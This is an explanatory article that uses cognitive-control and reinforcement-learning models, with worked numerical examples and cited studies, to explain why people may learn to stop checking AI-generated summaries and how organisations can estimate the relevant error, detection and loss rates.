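# How people learn whether checking AI advice is worth the effort

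## Why people might learn to stop checking AI advice

People who use AI systems decide many times a day whether to check what a system has told them. They mostly decide quickly, and they learn from what happens next. Psychologists and neuroscientists have modeled how people learn when mental effort is worthwhile. Applied to AI advice, these models predict that people can learn to stop checking even when checking is still worth their time.

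Suppose an office worker has to pass on the gist of long documents, such as supplier contracts and consultants' reports, and an AI system drafts the summaries. The worker can forward each summary as it is or first spend a minute comparing it with the source. Most of the summaries are right, but occasionally one gives a wrong date or omits the condition attached to an offer, and it reads as smoothly as the rest. If the worker forwards it, a colleague might notice the error a month later, or nobody might ever notice it.

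The minute of comparison is a *check*: an effortful attempt to find out whether a piece of AI advice is right before acting on it. The attempt is what counts. A worker who compares the two texts and misses the wrong date has still made a check. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, a theory of how people learn to judge claims with an AI assistant at hand, draws the line in the same place: a genuine attempt that ends in the wrong answer is a check, and a right answer copied from the assistant is not. Forwarding the summary untouched is *acceptance*, which means acting on AI advice without a check. (The worker could also ignore the summary and read the whole document, a possibility that turns out to matter.)

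Checking AI advice takes *cognitive control*, the effortful steering of attention and thought towards a goal and away from the automatic response. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word GREEN printed in red and has to name the colour of the print. This takes control because literate adults read words automatically. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) point out in *The expected value of control* that people who see such a word without any instruction simply read it. Reading and believing a fluent summary is plausibly automatic in much the same way, while checking it against page 14 of a contract takes control. The analogy is limited because a Stroop response takes a second or so, while a check takes a minute and draws on memory and judgement as well as attention.

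### What effort is worth

Shenhav and colleagues proposed that people settle how much control to exert by a kind of cost-benefit analysis. For any given amount of effort they consider what might happen, how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Then they subtract the cost of the effort itself. The result is the *expected value of control*:

EVC(effort, situation) = Σ [ Pr(outcome | effort, situation) × Value(outcome) ] − Cost(effort)

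Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes", and Pr(outcome | effort, situation) is the probability of an outcome given that much effort in that situation. The original formula uses a "control signal" instead of "effort", which covers both what the person attends to and how hard. The situation includes the person's own state, such as motivation, as well as the outside world. The cost rises with the intensity of the effort.

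The office worker might choose between not checking at all, skimming the source, and comparing the summary with the source line by line. The possible outcomes are that the worker sends on a correct summary, finds and fixes an error, or misses one. A more thorough check makes the worker more likely to catch and fix an error, but it takes more effort. The theory predicts that the worker will choose the option with the highest value.

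In the theory, the value of an outcome also includes later rewards: it is the immediate reward plus a discounted share of what the person can go on to gain. The discount sets how much later events count relative to present ones. It matters for summaries because checking one takes a minute now, while the embarrassment over a wrong date comes next month, if at all.

The formula describes someone who exerts just enough control to reach the goal, which doesn't imply laziness. A worker with accurate estimates of the probabilities and values would check the advice whenever checking was worth the minute it took. However, the 2013 theory does little to explain how people learn those estimates from experience.

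Shenhav and colleagues proposed the theory as an account of one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers still dispute whether activity there reflects control or learning, as *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* shows. The formula can describe behaviour well whichever side is right.

### Why effort counts as a cost

The formula subtracts a term for effort because people behave as if effort makes an option less valuable. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Kool, McGuire and colleagues tested whether the psychologist Clark Hull's "law of less work" applies to mental work. According to this law, an organism gradually learns to choose the less laborious of two equally rewarding actions.

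In the first experiment, 43 people made 500 choices each between two decks of cards. Each card showed a digit, and the digit's colour told the person whether to judge its size or whether it was even. In one deck the colour stayed the same as on the previous card nine times in ten, so the person could usually keep making the same judgement, while in the other it changed nine times in ten. Nobody told the participants about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often.

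The experimenters tried to rule out other explanations. Participants believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they had no reason to choose the easier deck to save time. Fourteen people made more errors on the easier deck but still chose it 80% of the time, so avoiding mistakes cannot fully explain the preference. Twelve people said they had not noticed any difference between the decks, even in retrospect, yet they chose the easier one on 71% of trials.

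Sorting digits is very different from reading contracts, and neither deck in the experiment paid more than the other. The result shows that mental effort affects people's choices, but not how much the effort of a one-minute document check would affect the choice of someone with a deadline.

Most researchers agree that mental effort is aversive, but it is unclear why, according to the review *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017). One possible explanation is opportunity cost, since attention spent checking a summary is not available for anything else. How unpleasant effort feels may also depend on who asks for it. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, effort that a task demanded was associated with unpleasant feelings, while effort that people saw themselves as choosing to give was associated with pleasant ones. So a check ordered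 by a manager could feel worse to the worker than the same check made out of pride in the work. *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding memory task, also distinguished effort from discomfort. It found that people's discomfort during the task predicted whether they would be willing to repeat it, while their ratings of effort did not.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes people as weighing the possible benefits of thinking harder about AI advice against the effort it seems to take.

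### How experience sets the value

Reinforcement learning is learning from consequences. A learner, which can be a person, an animal or a computer program, tries an action, finds out how well it went and adjusts its estimate of what the action is worth. The simplest rule for the adjustment is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The estimated value rises when the outcome is better than expected, falls when it is worse, and stays the same when it matches. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

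Both computer science and psychology use rules of this form. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, opens with one. A closely related rule in psychology is the Rescorla-Wagner model. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls it the cornerstone of modern theory on how animals learn associations, but says it has crucial shortcomings.

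Suppose the office worker's past experience puts the value of a check at 5, in minutes of trouble saved after subtracting the minute spent. Today's check finds nothing wrong. It has cost a minute and brought no visible return, so the outcome is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1:

new value = 5 + 0.1 × (−1 − 5) = 5 − 0.6 = 4.4

The worker doesn't have to do this calculation, and may notice only a faint sense of having wasted a minute. If every following check also comes out clean, the eighteenth in a row lowers the value to just below zero, and by the worker's own estimate, checking is no longer worth the effort. But if the next check finds an error that would have wasted an hour, the outcome is 59, and that single catch raises the value back to about 5.8.

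This result depends heavily on scoring a clean check as −1. Someone who enjoys the reassurance of having looked would score it higher, and the value they learn for checking would level off at a higher point, possibly above zero.

Researchers have already modeled effort as another action whose value is learned. In the computer model of *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, a simulated learner chooses on each trial whether to boost its attention, then updates the value of that choice by the reward it received minus a penalty for effort. With practice, the learner boosted its attention more often where rewards were high and less often where the penalty was high. In *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018) filled a gap in the 2013 theory with the Learned Value of Control (LVOC) model, in which people learn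 to predict the value of mental effort from features of a situation.

### The chain from rare errors to habitual acceptance

Put together, these ideas give a chain of five claims about AI advice:

1. Errors in the advice are rare.
2. Many of the errors that do occur go unnoticed.
3. Checks therefore seldom visibly pay.
4. The value that people have learned to put on checking falls.
5. Acceptance becomes the habit.

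Under the expected value of control theory, people check AI advice when doing so seems worth the effort. Under reinforcement learning, experience changes that judgment. Nobody appears to have fitted the LVOC model to data on AI advice, so the explanation as a whole is still a prediction, but its parts can be tested separately. Researchers can calculate what a check is worth, compare that with how much of its worth a worker sees, and use learning models to predict the worker's choices from that experience. They can then use records of behaviour to test whether checking declines and whether something else explains the decline. If the explanation is right, changing the feedback workers receive should change how much they check.

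Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, quote a public leaderboard on which the company Vectara measures how often AI summaries include claims that the source does not support. In October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers added such claims in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries. That is more often than "rare" suggests, though Vectara designed the test to stretch the strongest models, so routine documents may give lower rates, and many unsupported additions would make no difference to anyone. At an error rate of 6.5%, a worker who caught every error would still have about a 30% chance of eighteen clean checks in a row, compared with about 2% at an error rate of 19.2% and over 80% at 1%. The prediction that people will learn to stop checking is therefore strongest for the most reliable tools, or for workers who notice few of the errors.

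There is better support for the claim that errors escape notice. In the two studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), some participants received AI advice that omitted important details. They seldom verified it and submitted answers that omitted the same details, even though the experimenters had offered a bonus for the best response. Among participants who received advice, 53% of responses in one study and 25% in the other were very close to the AI's text. Omissions are probably harder to spot than errors such as wrong dates, so these studies may overstate how often other kinds of error escape notice. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message from their own business that credited a lawyer with arguing an appeal he had only written about. The message read naturally and was sent unchecked, and their fact-checking software flagged it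 only later.

If both claims hold, workers seldom see a benefit from checking. Checking a summary and missing its error feels the same to a worker as checking a perfect one, and accepting wrong advice feels the same as accepting good advice if the error never comes to light.

The central question is whether the value of checking then falls, and two recent models come close to addressing it. In Trattner's theory, people are less likely to check when the assistant seems more reliable and when checking takes more effort. But the theory assumes that a correct explanation follows every claim and reveals whether the assistant was right. The office worker never gets such an explanation, and the theory has so far been tested only in simulations. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) is closer to the office worker's situation. Its simulated users solve a task alone,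 accept an AI answer, or verify it, and they learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. Accepting an answer leaves them with a less precise and more favorable impression of the AI. Even so, checking collapsed in those simulations because users watched their peers. An index of overreliance was about 0.30 when users learned only from results, and rose to about 0.51 when seeing peers accept answers unchecked made acceptance more attractive.

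In both models people learn about the AI, whereas in the chain they learn about checking it. The two kinds of learning can lead to different conclusions. An office worker may believe, correctly, that one summary in ten contains a mistake and still have learned that checking isn't worth the minute it takes, because they have so rarely found an error.

The last claim, that acceptance becomes a habit, fits the theory's general account of habits. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, people exert control when their habitual responses would fail to get them what they want. If forwarding summaries has always seemed to work for someone, nothing prompts them to exert that control.

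Some people, though, find it easier to reject advice than to accept it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared an AI that sometimes withheld its advice with one that always gave it. When the AI always gave advice, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted less of it over time, although all of it was appropriate. The paper attributes this to the burden of deciding whether to rely on each new recommendation. These people seem to have avoided this effort by relying on their own judgement. An experienced office worker might do the same and go back to reading the contracts, in which case they would both check and accept less of the AI's advice.

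## Comparing what a check is worth with what experience shows

Learning to stop checking is a mistake only if checking was worth the effort. For the office worker with the AI-drafted summaries, that depends on a few quantities, only some of which show up in the worker's daily experience. The arithmetic below compares what a check is worth with what the worker sees. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result.

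### The cost of an error and the part the worker sees

The illustration needs six quantities, with costs in minutes:

- the *error rate*, e: the share of summaries with an error that matters (0.02)
- the *detection rate*, d: the chance that a check finds an error that is there (0.8)
- the *loss*, L: what an uncaught error costs (100)
- the *checking cost*, c: what one check costs (1)
- the *surfacing rate*, s: the chance that an accepted error later comes to light and someone traces it to the decision to accept (0.2)
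- the *catch reward*, g: whatever satisfaction, credit or pay the worker gets for finding an error (0)

The true cost counts everybody's time. The experienced cost counts only what the worker notices and connects with the decision to check or accept.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | True: 0. Experienced: 0 | True: L = 100. Experienced: s·L = 20 |
| **Check** | True: c = 1. Experienced: c = 1 | True: c + (1 − d)·L = 21. Experienced: c + (1 − d)·s·L − d·g = 5 |

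The entries for wrong advice are averages. When a worker accepts an error, somebody always loses 100 minutes, but the worker hears about it only one time in five. A check on a wrong summary misses the error one time in five, and somebody then loses the 100 minutes anyway.

Only 2% of summaries are wrong, so accepting costs e·L = 2 minutes per summary on average. Checking costs c + e·(1 − d)·L = 1.4 minutes. The difference is the true advantage of checking:

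true advantage = e·d·L − c = 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 − 1 = +0.6

The same subtraction with the experienced costs (0.4 minutes for accepting, 1.08 for checking) gives:

experienced advantage = e·d·(s·L + g) − c = 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 − 1 = −0.68

Checking all 1,000 summaries saves ten hours, but to the worker it appears to waste more than eleven. With no catch reward, checking appears worthwhile only if s is above 0.625, meaning that more than five in eight accepted errors come back to the person who accepted them.

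Setting g to zero is a strong assumption. It means that a worker who finds a wrong date feels nothing except the lost minute, whereas the earlier example of a learned value counted the whole hour that a catch saved. If each catch felt worth 42.5 minutes, the experienced advantage would be zero. If it felt worth 80 minutes, which is the part of the loss that usually stays hidden, the experienced advantage would match the true one.

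The formulas also assume that all errors are equally harmful, that no summary looks more suspect than another, and that fixing a caught error takes no time. If a fix took ten minutes, the true advantage would fall to 0.44.

With these numbers, checking is worth the effort once the error rate exceeds c/(d·L), or 1.25%, but it seems worthwhile only above c/(d·s·L), or 6.25%. Between those two rates, people learn from experience to skip checks that are worth making. Below 1.25%, they correctly learn that checking isn't worth the effort. If there is no catch reward, the upper limit is always 1/s times the lower one, so the range between them widens as errors become harder to trace.

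### When skipping the check is right

Suppose a better AI system gets only one summary in 200 wrong. The true advantage of checking is then 0.005 × 0.8 × 100 − 1 = −0.6, so a worker who checks everything loses an average of 0.6 minutes per summary. The experienced advantage is −0.92, which is also negative, so experience correctly favors not checking. But the worker can hardly tell this system from the first one, because errors rarely surface with either. One accepted summary in 250 leads to a surfaced error with the first system, and one in 1,000 does with the better system.

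Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes a case in which skipping the check would have been right. One AI model drafted short briefs of financial figures from company filings, and a second model reviewed them. The reviewer's instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. The reviewer, told nothing about this record, checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs alone.

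Skipping the review was defensible there only because Lijo had compared all 140 briefs with the filings. For the office worker, the equivalent evidence would be about 300 one-minute checks in a row that catch no errors. Checking is worth the effort when the share of checks that catch an error, e·d, is higher than c/L, which is 1%. If 299 checks in a row caught nothing, the worker could rule out a share above 1% with 95% confidence. The worker doesn't need to know e and d separately, but the checks have to cover a representative sample of the summaries.

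Lijo's own model of checking is the published model most similar to the formulas above, but it lets people decide how long to look. The longer they search, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute adds less. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly assumes that early checking catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking requires recalculation, outside sources or an expert.

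Suppose, as in Lijo's model, that the worker who finds 80% of errors in a minute finds them at a steady rate. The best check lasts about 44 seconds, catches 69% of errors and is worth 0.65 minutes, slightly more than the full minute's 0.6. A quick look is worthwhile even at error rates down to about 0.6%, where the full minute isn't. Considering only a full check or none is therefore a simplification, but a fairly harmless one in this example.

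In the model, people who know the true error rate check less as the AI improves. The two changes cancel out, so the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worth the effort. Up to that point, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate.

### What a check shows and acceptance hides

A worker who checks the summary also learns the *forgone outcome*, meaning what would have happened under the option not chosen. If the summary matches the contract, accepting it unchecked would almost certainly have been safe. If the date is wrong, accepting it would have passed the error on. A worker who accepts the summary without checking learns nothing comparable, since a forwarded summary that causes no trouble may still have been wrong.

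In the example, each summary has a 2% chance of containing an error. If a user checks the summary and finds no error, the chance falls to 0.4%. If the user accepts it without checking and nobody complains, the chance falls only to 1.6%.

The difference adds up slowly. Suppose the worker wants to know whether the AI system is wrong 2% of the time or 0.5%. A hundred clean checks are 3.4 times as likely with the better system as with the worse one, while a hundred uneventful acceptances are only 1.35 times as likely, which is very weak evidence.

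Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn about an adviser with and without this kind of information. Participants answered 30 difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth discussion measured how much influence the adviser had by then.

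When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to tell the two apart. People also relied heavily on the advice at first and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors, which suggests that many people begin by accepting advice.

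An adviser that is always wrong should be much easier to spot than one that is wrong 2% of the time. But the questions were hard and participants were not supposed to look anything up, whereas a worker with the contract at hand can check the advice in a minute.

Little research has examined how people learn in such conditions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI. Only six of those studies gave participants feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

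Silence can also mislead people about the AI itself. Their *perceived reliability*, the current belief about how often the AI is right, should ideally change only when they find out whether it was right. Trattner gives a simple formula for this:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + number seen to be right) / (k + number seen)

The initial statement is given the same weight as k observed cases. The office worker seldom finds out whether the AI was right, and may count it as a success whenever they accept its advice and notice no problem.

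Suppose someone has told the worker, correctly, that the system is right 98% of the time, and the worker gives this as much weight as 50 cases. After 30 uneventful acceptances, the perceived error rate is 1 in 80, or 1.25%, the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. But the worker has not confirmed that any of those 30 summaries was correct. The chance of such a run is 89% even though the system is still wrong 2% of the time.

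Lijo showed that a false belief of this kind can lead to large losses when AI reviewers hold it, though this isn't direct evidence about people. When the true error rate was 30% but the instructions gave it as 3%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who were given the true rate let no errors through. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of loss.

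### How checking comes and goes

The update rule for learned values predicts how this difference in information affects behaviour. Suppose the worker has accepted summaries for a long time without trouble. Accepting then has a learned value of 0, and checking has a learned value of −1 because it takes a minute, so the worker accepts.

Then a wrong date surfaces and costs 100 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.1:

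new value of acceptance = 0 + 0.1 × (−100 − 0) = −10

Checking, valued at −1, now looks better than acceptance, so the worker starts to check. Each check that finds no error shows that acceptance would have done no harm, and the worker moves the value of acceptance a tenth of the way back towards zero, first to −9, then to −8.1, then to −7.3. After 21 such checks the value is −1.09, and after 22 it is −0.98. Acceptance then looks slightly better than checking again, so the worker goes back to it.

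While the worker accepts summaries without checking them, an error surfaces with probability e·s = 0.004 per summary, or once in 250 summaries on average. The cycle then starts again, so the worker checks 22 of every 272 summaries, about 8%.

This assumes that none of the 22 checks catches an error, but each has a 1.6% chance of catching one, so there is a 30% chance of at least one catch. If the worker treats a catch as proof that acceptance would have lost 100 minutes, that catch lowers the value of acceptance again and prolongs the checking. The average run then lasts about 28 checks, and the worker checks about a tenth of all summaries.

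The calculation also assumes that the worker always takes the option with the higher learned value, that errors surface immediately, and that forgone outcomes count as much as experienced ones. It keeps the value of checking at −1, which ignores the rare case in which a check misses an error that later surfaces.

The learning rate matters too. The number of clean checks needed after a loss is the first whole number above

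ln(learning rate × L / c) / −ln(1 − learning rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A learning rate of 0.3 gives 10 checks and a rate of 0.05 gives 32. At 0.01, a single loss lowers the value of acceptance only to −1, level with checking, so it barely changes what the worker does.

A worker who checks a tenth of the summaries gets about a tenth of the benefit of checking them all. Over 1,000 summaries, accepting everything takes 2,000 minutes, checking everything takes 1,400, and checking a tenth takes about 1,940.

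The worker's own checks provide evidence that checking is worth the effort. They catch an error about once in 62 times, so accepting summaries unchecked would waste 1.6 minutes per summary on average, more than the minute a check takes. The worker still goes back to acceptance because a learning rate of 0.1 gives about two thirds of the weight to the last ten cases, which usually include no catch. Reliance on small samples, which means choosing by a few remembered cases, has a similar effect.

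A worker who averaged over thousands of summaries would instead keep whichever habit they started with, because each habit would produce evidence that supports it. Someone who began by checking would see that accepting a summary loses 1.6 minutes on average. Someone who began by accepting would see an average loss of only 0.4 minutes, the part that surfaces.

### When one bad experience lasts

The worker returns to accepting summaries only if they learn from the outcomes of options they didn't choose. If they instead learn about each option only by choosing it, a clean check doesn't change the value they give to accepting. After the loss surfaces, that value is −10 and the value of checking is about −1, so the worker checks. The −10 stays the same, so they check the next summary too. One bad experience therefore makes them check permanently, the reverse of the earlier prediction.

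This is the *hot stove effect*, which *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) identified in learning and in competition between organisations. The name comes from a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People and organisations repeat what has worked, so they rarely retry an option that at first looked worse than it was, or discover that they misjudged it. They do discover the faults of options that look better than they are, because they keep choosing them. Denrell later extended the argument, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, to people who choose a disappointing option less often but don't avoid it completely.

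It is doubtful that people discover the faults of accepting AI advice unchecked, even if they keep doing it, because they never find out about most of the errors they accept. Accepting the advice can therefore look better than it is for a very long time.

The condition for the reversal can be met to different degrees. A worker who learns from forgone outcomes at half the usual rate needs 45 clean checks after a loss instead of 22. At a tenth of the usual rate, the worker needs 230 and checks nearly half of all summaries, leaving catches aside.

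The result of a clean check is hard to miss, which counts against the reversal as long as the worker keeps checking. But a worker could put the result down to luck, or could give up on the AI system and read the contracts directly. A worker who gives up on it has no checks or forgone outcomes to learn from, so the hot stove effect should be strongest among people who abandon a tool after a bad error.

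The review *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists factors that make the effect more or less likely, including feedback about the option not chosen, the chance to take precautions, and people's beliefs about what caused the bad outcome. For example, a worker who thinks the AI failed because the contract was poorly scanned has little reason to distrust it on clean documents.

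In the simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, the effect appeared when learners weighted recent experience heavily, when they nearly always chose the option that currently looked best, or both. The worker in our example always chooses the option that looks better, so only seeing the outcomes of the option not chosen keeps the worker from staying cautious permanently.

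Experimental support for the effect is mixed. *The road not taken* reports two studies of whether people's wrong impressions of an option persist when they avoid it. The impressions persisted in the study where outcomes were losses or neutral, but not in the one where outcomes were gains or neutral. Accepting AI advice is closer to the study with losses, since the worker usually sees no consequence and occasionally a bad one.

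People may be slow to return to an option that has improved, even when they are shown the results they missed. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, options became better or worse over time. When people saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 44% of the time if an option had improved and 67% if one had worsened. When they also saw the results of the options they had not chosen, the figures were 52% and 64%, so the gap shrank from 23 percentage points to 12. Workers who got poor results from an old version of an AI system may likewise be slow to trust a better one, even after many checks that find no errors.

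Whether lasting caution is a mistake depends on the error rate. At 2%, a worker loses 1.4 minutes per summary by checking everything and 1.94 by checking on and off, so the worker who never forgets the wrong date does better. At 0.5%, lasting caution is a mistake, because checking everything loses 1.1 minutes per summary and accepting everything loses 0.5.

### Estimating the quantities

An organisation that wants to use the formulas has to replace the made-up numbers with its own. The last column below uses the worked example to show how to recognise a wrong estimate.

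| Quantity | How to estimate it | Sign of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | Compare a random sample of AI output with its sources, and count only errors that matter | Checks don't catch about 16 errors per 1,000 |
| Detection rate, d | Have someone carefully reread items that workers have already checked | Rereading doesn't turn up about 4 missed errors per 1,000 |
| Loss, L | Record the time people spend on errors that surface | One large loss outweighs all the others together |
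| Checking cost, c | Time the checks, including the interruption to other work | Workers pass over checks that the formula rates as clearly worthwhile, even when they know the error rate |
| Surfacing rate, s | Reread accepted items and find out how many of the errors had already come to light | Reports don't arrive about 4 times per 1,000 accepted items |

If the number of errors workers catch falls from 16 to 8 per 1,000 checks, the AI may have improved or the workers may be reading less carefully. Rereading a sample of the checked items can distinguish between these causes.

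Published measurements give a starting point for estimating the error rate. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of news articles from three web browsers in February and March 2026. On average, 2.5% of the sentences in a summary contradicted the article, and another 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. In a closer reading of 90 summaries, nine (10%) contained a made-up claim.

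The rate is 2.5% or 10% depending on the unit, and the rate per summary is the relevant one because a worker accepts or checks a whole summary. The kind of error also matters. Many of the contradictions were small, such as crediting a statement to several people when one person had made it. Only 12% to 42% of summaries, depending on the browser, were accurate in every sentence, but most of the inaccuracies would cause no trouble.

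The 2% error rate in the worked example would fit these data if one made-up claim in five were serious. If all were serious, the error rate would be 10%, the true advantage of checking would be 7 minutes per summary, and even the experienced advantage would be positive, at 0.6 minutes. The prediction that people will wrongly stop checking therefore depends on a judgement about which errors count as serious.

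Question answering shows similar rates. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 searches and found Google's AI-written answers correct 91% of the time with Gemini 3, up from 85% with Gemini 2. The share of correct answers that the linked sources did not support rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had serious flaws. If the figures are right, the error rate fell while checking became harder, since a user who follows the links will often find nothing that shows whether the answer is correct.

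**The effort of checking** is the easiest quantity to measure, at least in minutes, but it varies enormously between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that when people review everything, whether an AI tool is worth using depends on how much effort checking takes relative to producing the work. Checking fields copied out of documents takes little effort, but checking work that depends on judgement can take nearly as much as deciding from scratch.

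GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, gives a rough upper end for how long checking takes. According to Lijo, its experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. If 20% of drafts contain an error and a 109-minute check catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error would have to waste more than eleven hours for checking to save time on average. Time also doesn't measure how unpleasant the effort feels, so predictions based on time alone probably underestimate how much checking puts people off.

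**Loss.** The loss from a missed error can be estimated from records of errors that surfaced, but these may be a biased sample, because errors that cause large losses are more likely to come to light. It can be easier to ask, as Lijo does for AI tools in general, how large the loss would have to be to change the decision. For the office worker, that threshold is c/(e·d), or 62.5 minutes, so the worker only has to judge whether a typical missed error wastes more than about an hour.

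Research offers few ready-made figures for the detection rate. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish trying to verify AI advice from succeeding. They found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, while few measured verification directly.

An organisation can measure how often checks catch mistakes by deliberately planting known errors in AI output, but the result depends on which errors it plants. In Lijo's tests, an AI reviewer that looked up at least one line caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error. The wrong-company figures often left a visible duplicate. The detection rate for omissions may be even lower.

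The **surfacing rate** is the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody has a list of the errors that went unnoticed. Studies of made-up references in scientific papers show how many can go unnoticed. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit of biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of the year, and puts the 2023 rate at one in 2,828. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that manuscripts with invented citations were more likely to fail screening, but most of the invented citations still entered the scholarly record.

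A made-up reference is also unusually easy to detect, since anyone can search for the title. People probably notice a missing condition in a contract summary less often. Even when someone finds an error, the person who accepted it may never hear about it.

Estimating s directly takes a lot of work. At an error rate of 2%, someone would have to reread 1,000 accepted summaries to find about 20 errors, which would take 167 hours at ten minutes per summary. If four of those errors had already surfaced, the estimate of s would be 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.44. The whole interval lies below 0.625, so in the worked example even this rough estimate would be enough to predict that checking will look like a waste of time.

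The surfacing rate doesn't affect whether people should check, because it appears only in the formula for the experienced advantage. For the true advantage, the error rate is the more dangerous figure to get wrong. In Lijo's model, underestimating an AI's error rate tenfold can lead to almost five times as much loss as overestimating it tenfold. An organisation that is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

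## Modelling how people learn when mental effort pays

The update rule used so far keeps one value for checking and one for accepting across all tasks, but office workers are more selective. They might compare every contract summary with its source and forward meeting minutes without checking them. In the Learned Value of Control (LVOC) model of Lieder and colleagues, people predict the value of effort in each situation from features they can see before they start. An experience with one kind of summary therefore changes what they do with similar ones.

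### Effort as a choice

The model treats the choice of how hard to think as a Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision problem in reinforcement learning. A robot in a maze faces such a problem when it picks its next move. In the LVOC model the moves are mental, and the problem has five parts:

- the person's current beliefs about the situation and about their own progress
- the beliefs they start with
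- the available *control signals*, each of which sets what to attend to and how strongly
- the probability that a given signal leads from one set of beliefs to another
- the reward, which is the value of the outcome minus the cost of the effort

At the start, the office worker believes only that a summary of a scanned contract has arrived and that it reads well. The worker can forward the summary, skim the contract, or compare the two line by line. Skimming may lead to a new belief, such as that a clause number looks wrong, which makes a closer reading well worth the time. The value of skimming includes the value of these later steps, provided the worker keeps choosing sensibly.

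Calculating this value exactly would itself take effort, and often there is no time. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which restates the model for the reasoning of language models, notes that a habitual response can finish within hundreds of milliseconds. Lieder and colleagues propose that people instead learn to estimate the value from experience. In the model, people learn how much each feature of a situation adds to the value, rather than a separate value for every situation, because hardly any situation comes up twice.

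### The weighted sum

With a single kind of effort, such as the depth of a check, the estimate is:

LVOC = w₀ + Σ wₖ·fₖ + v₀·c + Σ vₖ·fₖ·c − cost(c) − u·T

The original formula allows for several control signals at once and adds up the terms in c over all of them.

| Term | Meaning | For the office worker |
|---|---|---|
| c | Intensity of control | Depth of the check, from 0 (accept) to 1 (line by line) |
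| fₖ | Features of the situation, usually 1 if present and 0 if absent | The topic is a contract; the source is a scan; the summary sounds unsure; this supplier has caused trouble before |
| w₀, wₖ | How well things turn out whatever the effort | Contracts from this supplier tend to go wrong |
| v₀ | What control adds in any situation | Minutes that a full check saves in general |
| vₖ | How much more or less control adds when a feature is present | Extra minutes that a check saves when the source is a scan |
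| cost(c) | Cost of the effort itself | The strain of concentrating |
| u·T | Cost of the time taken, T | The minute spent |

In the simulations of Stroop and similar tasks, the cost of effort rises exponentially with the intensity of control, c: cost(c) = exp(a·c + b). With the values fitted to one Stroop experiment, raising control from zero to half adds about 1.2 units of cost, and raising it from half to full adds another 2.7. Time costs $8 an hour, so a one-minute check would cost 13 cents before counting the mental effort.

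The terms without c are the same whatever the worker does, so they don't affect how deeply to check, but they do affect learning. When the worker accepts a summary without checking it, c is 0 and every term containing c vanishes. If an error then surfaces, the worker learns directly only that contracts from this supplier tend to go wrong. To conclude that a check would have helped, the worker needs some idea of how this supplier's contracts turn out after a check. Someone who has checked a few of them should therefore learn more from the same error than someone who has always accepted the summaries.

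### How the weights change

For each weight, a person in the model holds a best guess and a degree of uncertainty. Bayes' rule combines these with each new experience:

new belief in a set of weights ∝ old belief × probability of the experience if those weights were right

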